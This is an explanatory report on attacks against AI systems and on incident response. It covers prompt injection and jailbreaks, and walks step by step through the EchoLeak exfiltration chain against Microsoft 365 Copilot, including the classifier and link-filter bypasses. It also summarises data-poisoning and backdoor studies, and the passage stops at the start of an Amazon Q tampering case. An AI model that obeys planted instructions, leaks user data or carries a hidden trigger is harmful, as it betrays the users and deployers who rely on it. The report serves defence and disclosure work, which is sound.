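# Adversarial attacks on AI systems and coordinated response to AI security incidents

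## How AI systems are attacked and who can respond

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, leak information or give up its capabilities. In 2006 researchers showed how to corrupt the data from which a security program learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 they did the same to a spam filter. Their field, adversarial machine learning, now also covers attacks on language models that search company files and write software, and on agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and use its output to trigger actions such as sending an email or running a command. Attacks on agents can do more harm than getting spam past a filter, because a fooled agent can send a company's documents to a stranger.

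Attacks on deployed systems are also an organisational problem, because one company may train the model, another run it, and a third build it into a product. The people whose data leaks may have no contract with any of them. An incident is an event in which someone compromises an AI system or the system causes harm or unauthorised effects. The useful questions about an incident are usually what failed, who noticed, whom they told and when, and who could fix it.

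### Six kinds of attack

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on AI systems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on both predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The March 2025 edition is the latest NIST lists.

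Attackers can target an AI system during training or after deployment. Their access also varies. Some control part of the training data, some can alter the model itself, some can only query it as ordinary users do, and some control a resource, such as a web page, that the system will later read. Most of their goals fit categories long used in computer security. An attack on availability stops legitimate users from getting service, an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information. For generative AI, a further category is misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

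| Attack | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Usual goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of an input, or queries | Integrity | Marks on a stop sign make a vision system classify it as a speed limit |
| Poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, or the model | Integrity, availability | An attacker buys a web domain that a public dataset points to and swaps its pages |
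| Privacy attack | Deployment | Queries | Privacy | Repeated queries reveal whether one patient's record was in the training data |
| Direct prompting | Deployment | Queries, as the user | Misuse, privacy, integrity | A role-play persona draws a chatbot into answering what it would normally refuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Something the system will read | Integrity, privacy, availability | A web page carries text that makes a shopping assistant recommend a fraudulent product |
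| Supply-chain attack | Development | A model or component that others adopt | Integrity, misuse | A free pre-trained model contains a hidden trigger that survives the adopter's own training |

The rows overlap because Vassilev and colleagues treat data poisoning of generative AI as part of the supply-chain problem, since developers gather training text from sources they do not control and in quantities nobody can check by hand. One estimate they cite puts the ideal training set for a model of 520 billion parameters at 11 trillion tokens (word fragments). An attacker may need to poison only a small portion of such a set. This can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers bad behaviour whenever it appears in a query, while the model otherwise behaves normally. Dataset publishers can issue cryptographic fingerprints that let developers check whether a page has changed since it was collected,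 but these cannot reveal pages that were already poisoned when collected. The term "data poisoning" can also cover tampering with documents that a deployed system looks up, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as indirect prompt injection.

Model extraction, which is classed as a privacy attack, has a strict and a wider sense. In the strict sense, the attacker tries to recover a model's internal structure and parameters by querying it. Exact recovery is impossible, according to research, though one team did derive part of the internals of commercial language models this way. In the wider sense, which is the one that matters to rival developers, the attacker queries a model at scale and trains another model on the answers, copying its abilities without recovering any parameters.

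Direct prompting attacks, better known as jailbreaking, use input written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations for why handmade jailbreaks work. The first is that developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that puts those aims in conflict. The second is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. A model may have learned to handle an obscure language or a simple cipher without seeing any refusals in it, so it may answer a request in that form that it would refuse in plain English. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks by having one model propose prompts and another judge the target's responses. Some prompts found using openly released models also work on closed ones, so keeping a model's parameters secret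 offers less protection than one might expect.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system in full. This is the sensible way to test a defence, though it may seem unrealistic. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack knowing what protections are in place, and revises it until it works.

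### Why instructions and data run together

Indirect prompt injection exploits how a language model receives its input. The deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents the system has fetched and the results of any tools it has called all go into one sequence of tokens. The model computes a continuation from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency the model has learned from examples, which no separate software enforces. The model can therefore follow instructions contained in a web page.

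Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run. Language models have no equivalent defense, and it is hard to see what one would look like, since people want these systems to act on what they read. For example, a user might reasonably ask a model to "do what my manager asks for in this email," which makes the email a source of instructions.

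The attacker in direct prompting is the user, while indirect injection comes from a third party who may never touch the system, and the user is often the victim. Researchers have hidden instructions in unseen parts of a page, split them across several pages, and made a model leak data by requesting a web address containing the stolen text. They have also described an email that makes an assistant send copies of it to everyone in the user's address book. EchoLeak, in which instructions hidden in an email reached an office assistant, is another example of indirect injection.

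To defend against prompt injection, developers can train models to rank sources of instructions by trust, and deployers can mark untrusted text, filter it, or run a second model to look for injections. The second model can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the first. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current mitigations do not give full protection, and they suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit the harm they can cause. For example, a designer might let one model read untrusted documents and give only a different model permission to act.

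### Who can see what, and who can change it

An insurer might use a claims assistant that reads the letters and PDFs customers upload, looks up their policies and drafts replies. The developer trained the underlying model and can change its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. A cloud host runs the model on its servers. The insurer is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work. A tool supplier sells the connector that lets the assistant search policy records. All four are operators, organisations that build, host, deploy or supply tools to an AI system and can act on a failure in it. If a claimant uploads a PDF containing invisible text and the assistant attaches another customer's medical file to its reply, that other customer is the affected party and may not even know that the assistant exists.

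The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests showed. It may see none of the insurer's traffic in this arrangement, since its access depends on the contract and on who runs the servers. It can retrain the model to resist such documents, which would help every customer, but that takes time and may change the model's behaviour in other ways. If it has released the weights openly, it cannot make anyone install the retrained version.

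The host sees requests from many customers at once. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to handling security incidents, notes that this may let a service provider detect malicious activity sooner than any single customer and protect the others once one has been attacked. The host can block an account, add a filter or switch the service off, but it usually lacks context. For example, it can see that a reply included a medical file without knowing which claimant should have received it.

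The insurer has that context: the original PDF, the customer records and, if it kept them, the assistant's logs. The insurer can rewrite the system prompt, narrow the assistant's permissions, require a clerk to approve each reply, or turn the assistant off within minutes. But it cannot retrain the model or tell whether other insurers are receiving the same PDF.

The tool supplier sees nothing wrong, because the request for a policy record came with valid credentials and the connector returned the record. The supplier can revoke those credentials or change the connector so that it returns only the file of the customer whose claim is open. That may be the best fix for this attack, but the supplier will not consider it until someone reports the problem.

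The affected party cannot change the system but may be the first to notice an incident, for example when a stranger writes to say they have received the wrong medical file. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and take those reports seriously.

Vassilev and colleagues observe that this division of labour is more common in generative AI than in older machine learning. A weakness in one widely used model can affect every product built on it, and each product adds its own weaknesses. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, lists fragmented accountability across the value chain among the main points discussed at its 2025 Athens Roundtable. Contracts are the usual remedy. Nelson and colleagues want them to specify who handles what, who receives what information, and when a provider may act on its customer's behalf, for example by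 cutting off a service to contain an attack. They also mention that a contract may restrict a provider from sharing even sanitised details of an incident with its other customers. Such a clause protects the insurer's reputation, but it also prevents the provider from warning other insurers about the PDF.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who say that AI companies should "report incidents" may mean any of several things. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI developers, tried to distinguish them at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. Its director, Chris Meserole, argued in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that people use the terms for these activities interchangeably and so risk building mechanisms that do not suit their purpose. His slides, which NIST published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response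 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define three activities.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice from industry to a designated government authority that a qualifying incident has happened. It is due within a set period after the incident, and its purpose is to allow oversight of the industry as a whole. Incident response is the real-time work, among internal teams and affected parties, of containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it.

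For the insurer, response, reporting and sharing would be different tasks. Response would mean turning off the assistant and asking the tool supplier to restrict the connector. Reporting would mean notifying a regulator, if a law requires it. Sharing would mean describing the hidden-text trick to other companies, probably without naming the insurer. Sharing would be just as worthwhile if the attack had failed and been only a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

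The Forum's slides also warn against some mistakes in the design of such schemes. Companies will presumably share less in a voluntary exchange if they fear it will trigger a legal duty to report. A very short deadline leaves no time for proper analysis. And requiring companies to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. These warnings seem right, though the Forum is hardly neutral. It runs its own channel for sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, it takes no part in mandatory reporting, and its supporters are the companies that reporting laws would bind.

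The slides list affected parties among the actors in response, but have no separate category for the duty to inform them, such as telling a customer that their medical file was exposed. Nelson and colleagues divide communication about an incident into four kinds: coordination among those handling it; formal notification of customers, employees, partners, regulators and others affected; public statements; and voluntary sharing of threat information. Grouping regulators with customers obscures the fact that an operator can meet a regulator's deadline and still leave the customer uninformed for months.

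### The response cycle and where AI strains it

Security teams have had standard guidance on incident response since NIST published its first guide in 1991, as Nelson (2026) recounts in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The current guide, Special Publication 800-61, reached its third revision in April 2025. The 2012 revision described response as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that fed back into preparation. Incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually resolved each one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues divided the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation that continues whether or not an incident has occurred. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, and teams feed lessons back into the process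 as soon as they learn them.

A response typically begins with monitoring tools collecting events and software filtering them down to a number that people can examine. Analysts compare the remaining events with set criteria and decide whether to declare an incident. The team estimates how severe the incident is and ranks it against whatever else is going on, since the guide advises against handling incidents in order of arrival. It then either stops the attacker at once or takes the risk of watching for a while to learn more. Containment keeps the damage from spreading. Eradication removes the attacker's foothold and deals with the weaknesses that allowed it. Recovery means restoring systems from clean backups, installing patches, changing passwords and checking that everything works. Finally, the team writes up what happened.

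The guide takes its definition of an "incident" from US law. Broadly, an incident is an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. The claims assistant's leak clearly qualifies, but an assistant giving a customer harmful advice with no attacker involved probably does not. In *AI Incident Management*, the opening talk of the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) therefore proposed separate categories for attacks on an AI system and for harm from its misuse or malfunction. The categories overlap, since the talk's examples put model theft in the first but put a threat actor who trains an uncensored model on another model's output, which closely resembles theft, in the second.

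Opinions differ on how well the cycle suits AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the workshop that the planning cycle is the same, with new assets and new ways of failing. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the classical cycle still applies, but said that agents create a gap in each of its phases. NIST's later report on the workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, goes further, warning that traditional cycles "may fracture or be incomplete". Saul and Lambros both work for companies that sell help with the problem, so their word alone should not settle how serious it is. But the difficulties they describe are real, and the insurer would face most of them.

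The insurer's investigators would start by trying to reproduce the failure, the usual way to find a fault in software. A language model typically picks each token partly at random, so the same PDF might cause a leak one day and a harmless reply the next. The host may also have updated the model in the meantime, and the records it retrieved may have changed. The insurer would need the model version, its settings, the full input (including fetched documents) and every tool call, all saved before anyone knew they would matter. Lambros calls such a record a "reproducibility envelope". In the abstracts that NIST collected, James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, which suggests that many organisations do not have one. Logging everything also creates a privacy risk, because a claims assistant's logs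 are full of medical records.

Repair is harder still, because no patch stops the model from being open to instructions in documents. The insurer can strip invisible text from PDFs and the supplier can tighten the connector. Those changes properly fix this route, but an attacker who words the next instruction differently may find another. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, much of which rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions. The widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs, and people adopt defences because they seem to work. Poisoning also makes backups, the other standard repair tool, less reliable. An earlier copy of a poisoned model is clean only if it was made before the poisoning, which may be impossible to date, and researchers have found backdoors that persist through further training.

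Containment is also different for AI systems. Responders are used to taking infected computers off the network, but an agent with valid credentials for a dozen services is not confined to one machine, and Lambros argues that responders have to cut its permissions instead. Saul's examples of containment choices are stopping an agent halfway through a task, going back to an older version of the model, and isolating a document store that other systems depend on. The people who understand the models may never have taken part in an incident response.

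Evidence of an attack may be spread across several companies. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the company that owns the systems the agent touched holds their audit logs. In the insurer's case, the host has the model's inputs and outputs, the supplier has the record of the query, the insurer has the PDF, and the misdirected medical file is in a stranger's inbox. Somebody has to put these together, probably by matching timestamps, before anyone can tell whether the assistant was attacked or simply made a mistake. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to arrange in advance how they will coordinate with affected parties. If the insurer's contracts don't cover access to logs,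 it will have to ask the host and the supplier for them as a favour, when all three companies have reason to worry about being blamed.

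## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in an email to an office assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Microsoft builds and hosts Copilot and runs the mailboxes and document stores it searches, so the company held nearly all the evidence, whereas the insurer's evidence was scattered across several companies. The underlying model, however, was OpenAI's GPT-4. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that a stranger could send an employee one email and later receive company data on the stranger's server, without the employee clicking anything. They told Microsoft privately, Microsoft repaired the service, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025.

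### How the email got in and the data got out

The discoverers' account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches the employee's mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats. It then puts the passages that look relevant into the model's input with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders cannot query a company's Copilot, but they can put text where it searches by emailing an employee.

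The attacker still needs Copilot to retrieve that particular email. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers, and fetch those closest to the question. A short email comes up only for questions on its subject. Aim therefore wrote a long email that the system would split into pieces, each with a heading on a different everyday topic, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and the same instructions underneath. Aim did not know how Copilot's search engine worked, so this explanation is partly a guess. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

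"Zero-click" therefore needs a small qualification. In Ravia's account, the attack doesn't begin until the employee asks Copilot something. This requirement offers little protection, because employees use Copilot by asking it things. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, gave a less detailed account to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. He said that Copilot scans mail in the background, which makes it sound as if the attack began when the email arrived.

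Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the stranger's text was in the same input sequence as the employee's question, and the model could treat it as instructions. Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model to catch planted instructions. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Office emails often contain requests, so a filter that blocked every request would block much of the ordinary mail. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier.

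The instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The stranger was in effect using the employee's access. Copilot's access controls had not failed in the usual sense, because the employee was entitled to see the documents and Copilot was working on the employee's behalf.

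The attacker then needed a way to get the data out, and Copilot could not send email by itself. But its answers could contain links, and a web address can carry data, because whoever runs the server sees the whole address that a browser requests. Aim's instructions had Copilot write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data inside the address. Microsoft had foreseen this, and Copilot removed external links from its answers. However, Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some. At this stage, the employee still had to click the link to send the data to the attacker.

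Aim removed the click by replacing the link with an image, since browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft also had a safeguard against this, a content security policy that lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, including a Teams service that would fetch any address a browser passed to it. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the data. Aim had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation from a stranger. The email also included a request that its "recipient" never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.

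The attack could extract anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, the retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the organisation. It could not extract an entire mailbox at once.

In *EchoLeak*, a later case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) match each step of the attack with possible defences. They expect that labelling outside text as untrusted would help against the planted instructions but would not reliably stop the automatic leak, while a strict policy on what the browser may load would stop it. That seems right, because ordinary software can enforce an exact list of permitted addresses. But they worked from public material and ran no experiments, so their table of which defence stops which step is based on reasoning alone.

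The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a link post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, found the attack less novel. He had seen the same pattern in a dozen products, and calls it a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was a first is narrower than it sounds, because it rests on EchoLeak avoiding two limits of earlier attacks. Those attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very restricted data.

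### Private notice, repair and publication

Aim and Microsoft followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and publishes at an agreed time, usually after the repair. The finder delays publicity so that criminals do not learn of the flaw first, and the vendor accepts that the flaw will become public.

Aim reported EchoLeak to the Microsoft Security Response Center in January. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Gruss said the process took five months in total, "on the (very) high side" for such work, because the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Aim held back its research until the repair was complete.

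Microsoft also gave the flaw a number, CVE-2025-32711. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each disclosed flaw an identifier so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. Some vendors, including Microsoft, are allowed to assign these identifiers to flaws in their own products. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record, Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June. The entry describes an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

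Administrators traditionally use a CVE record to work out whether their installed version of a program needs a patch. The EchoLeak record gives no version numbers, and GCVE's copy of it, *CVE-2025-32711*, shows that Microsoft tagged the product as an exclusively hosted service. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft published the notice only for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Transparency is still a good reason to number flaws in hosted AI products, because a company whose supplier repairs them silently has no way of knowing that its documents were exposed to theft.

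Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Under both assessments, an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft also counted a slight loss of integrity and damage beyond the vulnerable component. Without those two judgements the formula gives 7.5, so they probably explain the gap. The second is debatable, because an assistant and the mailbox it searches could be counted as one component or two.

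The only reported theft using EchoLeak was Aim's own demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production system. Microsoft's advisory listed the flaw as not exploited, and a spokesperson thanked Aim for a report that let the company act "before our customers were impacted". Microsoft may well be right that nobody was harmed, but outsiders can't easily check because the requests passed through Microsoft's services and the attack concealed its source from the employee. The spokesperson's statement does not explain how Microsoft looked for earlier attacks.

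It is also unclear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's earlier question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If the earlier page is correct, a deployer could have blocked the attack this way, but the assistant would also have ignored emails from clients. No deployer had any reason to make that change during the five months of secrecy. The secrecy was probably still worth it, since publishing in January would have given attackers a method before Microsoft had a fix.

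### The same weakness in other products

Microsoft hosted the product, so it could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once without their cooperation. It could also change the surrounding filters and services without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model. The fix closed the routes that Aim had found, but the product still mixed trusted and untrusted text, which Gruss considers the basic design flaw.

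Other products had the same design. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's address. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's company might have seen no trace of it in its security logs. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. In GeminiJack, instructions planted in Google Docs or calendar entries extracted company data when an employee's search retrieved them. Google later separated two of its products to deal with the problem, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. In June 2026, Copilot received another CVE number for a command injection that disclosed information, listed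 in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but it is unclear from the short description whether hidden instructions were again the cause.

Each vendor repaired its own product. Gruss told Goldman that he hoped publication would make other vendors with similar flaws "wake up", but warnings spread slowly when vendors have to read the news and recognise that it applies to them. Relying on publication is worse for jailbreaks, because the same input can work on models from several developers, and one developer's fix doesn't protect the others' users.

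### A flaw with no single owner

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 30 other researchers proposed a remedy in the paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough". As Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises it, the proposal has three parts. Outsiders would report flaws on a standard form and follow good-faith rules, such as not harming users and protecting their privacy. Developers would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow those rules, since many companies' terms forbid the probing that finds flaws. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of what each had done.

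The proposal also covers flaws outside security, such as a model inventing facts or reading medical images less accurately for some racial groups. This is sensible, because such failures harm users even without an attacker. But reports of dangerous flaws could get lost among complaints about wrong answers, and adjusting a link filter cannot fix a biased model.

Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on similar grounds, arguing that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if fixes do take a long time, that seems a poor reason to refuse reports. Developers may also be reluctant for a less respectable reason, fear of lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in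 2024 that a written record of known risks could help people who sue a developer prove negligence.

A coordination centre would also create risks. It would hold working attacks on unfixed flaws, which would make it a target for theft, and each additional recipient could leak them. Disclosure would also be harder to time, because Aim had to wait for only one company, while a centre dealing with a dozen would have to wait for the slowest or publish while that company's users were still exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose notifying all affected developers at once and setting a limited embargo, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done for ordinary software. That prevents one company from burying a finding, but it doesn't help people running openly released models that nobody can update for them.

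Parts of the proposal existed by mid-2026. On 1 July several of the researchers behind it released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one form into a machine-readable report for several recipients. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Recipients did not pass reports on by default, so a researcher with a jailbreak that worked on ten models had to file ten reports. The new form has six required fields and shows others only when relevant. Developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but the demonstration version delivers reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

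Developers' own reporting channels had improved unevenly. Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI still require an agreement that bars disclosure without consent, and that Anthropic's applies even after a fix. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

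Barton-Cooper and Gleave find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from the changes they want, but one of their examples is hard to dismiss. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's contact address for problems with its models, enclosing redacted evidence that a jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

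## Poisoned training data and a tampered coding assistant

Aim Security's email reached Copilot while people were using it. Attackers can also compromise an AI system earlier, by planting text in a developer's training data or changing the software a vendor ships. The deployer then installs a system that is already faulty, and usually can't inspect the training data or the vendor's build process.

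### The 250-document experiment

Early poisoning experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because developers train larger models on more text, this implied that larger models would be harder to poison. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they kept the number of poisoned documents the same while the models and their training sets grew.

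The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

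The team then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens are, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about one token in 620,000. The attack still worked when the share fell more than twentyfold, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution from the extra clean text.

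Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model of 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later, much smaller training stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

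### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish was a convenient test because the team could measure it in a model before any fine-tuning. It was also easy to implant. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training. So the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model steal data. It also doesn't show that the backdoor would survive the training developers do after pretraining, or that the result holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

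In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

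Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others were ordinary prose, written as changelogs or forum answers, which stated that the trigger called for the command. The prose documents worked better in most cases, perhaps because clean training teaches an agent how to behave in conversations but does not correct false facts it has picked up. Success also depended on the type of trigger. When poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, the largest model produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in something the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which favours the attacker, but an agent with many users would meet the trigger many times.

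Those results required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, a single 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. With 50,000, the rate was lower, at 0.8%, so results this low are mostly noise, although the model never produced the command without the trigger. Attack success rose with model size, but every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the study doesn't show whether a constant number of documents would be enough for this behaviour as training sets grow.

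The evidence on that point is better for fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to give a 4-billion-parameter agent a hidden habit of calling a tool. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues had found, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but this behaviour took more examples to instil than gibberish output did.

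All these researchers put the poison directly into their own training sets, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments on public web pages would get through. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. They simulated the attack by replacing comments in saved copies of pages, so nothing harmful went online. About 72% of the planted comments remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, the estimated share of crawled pages where a planted comment would get through.

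At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of those pages would have no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped them would need to post roughly 6,000 comments, provided the sites accepted them and a crawler collected the pages afterwards. Software can post that many. But the team's comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, this removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

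Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over its rival, and found that larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoor. The backdoor's trigger may explain the difference. A general bias affects ordinary answers, so clean training can correct it, but clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it rarely changes the model's response to the trigger. This is only a guess, and the studies differ in other ways.

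Together, the studies make it plausible that an outsider could poison a commercial model, but the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much effort a serious attack would take. Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers' main obstacle was getting text into the training data at all. Graf and colleagues' estimates make that obstacle look smaller than it did in 2025.

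### Amazon Q: an instruction in an official release

In July 2025 an outsider put an instruction for an AI agent into Amazon Q Developer without touching any training data. The product is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and programmers can install it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The extension's source code is public on GitHub, where outsiders can read it but should not be able to change it without approval.

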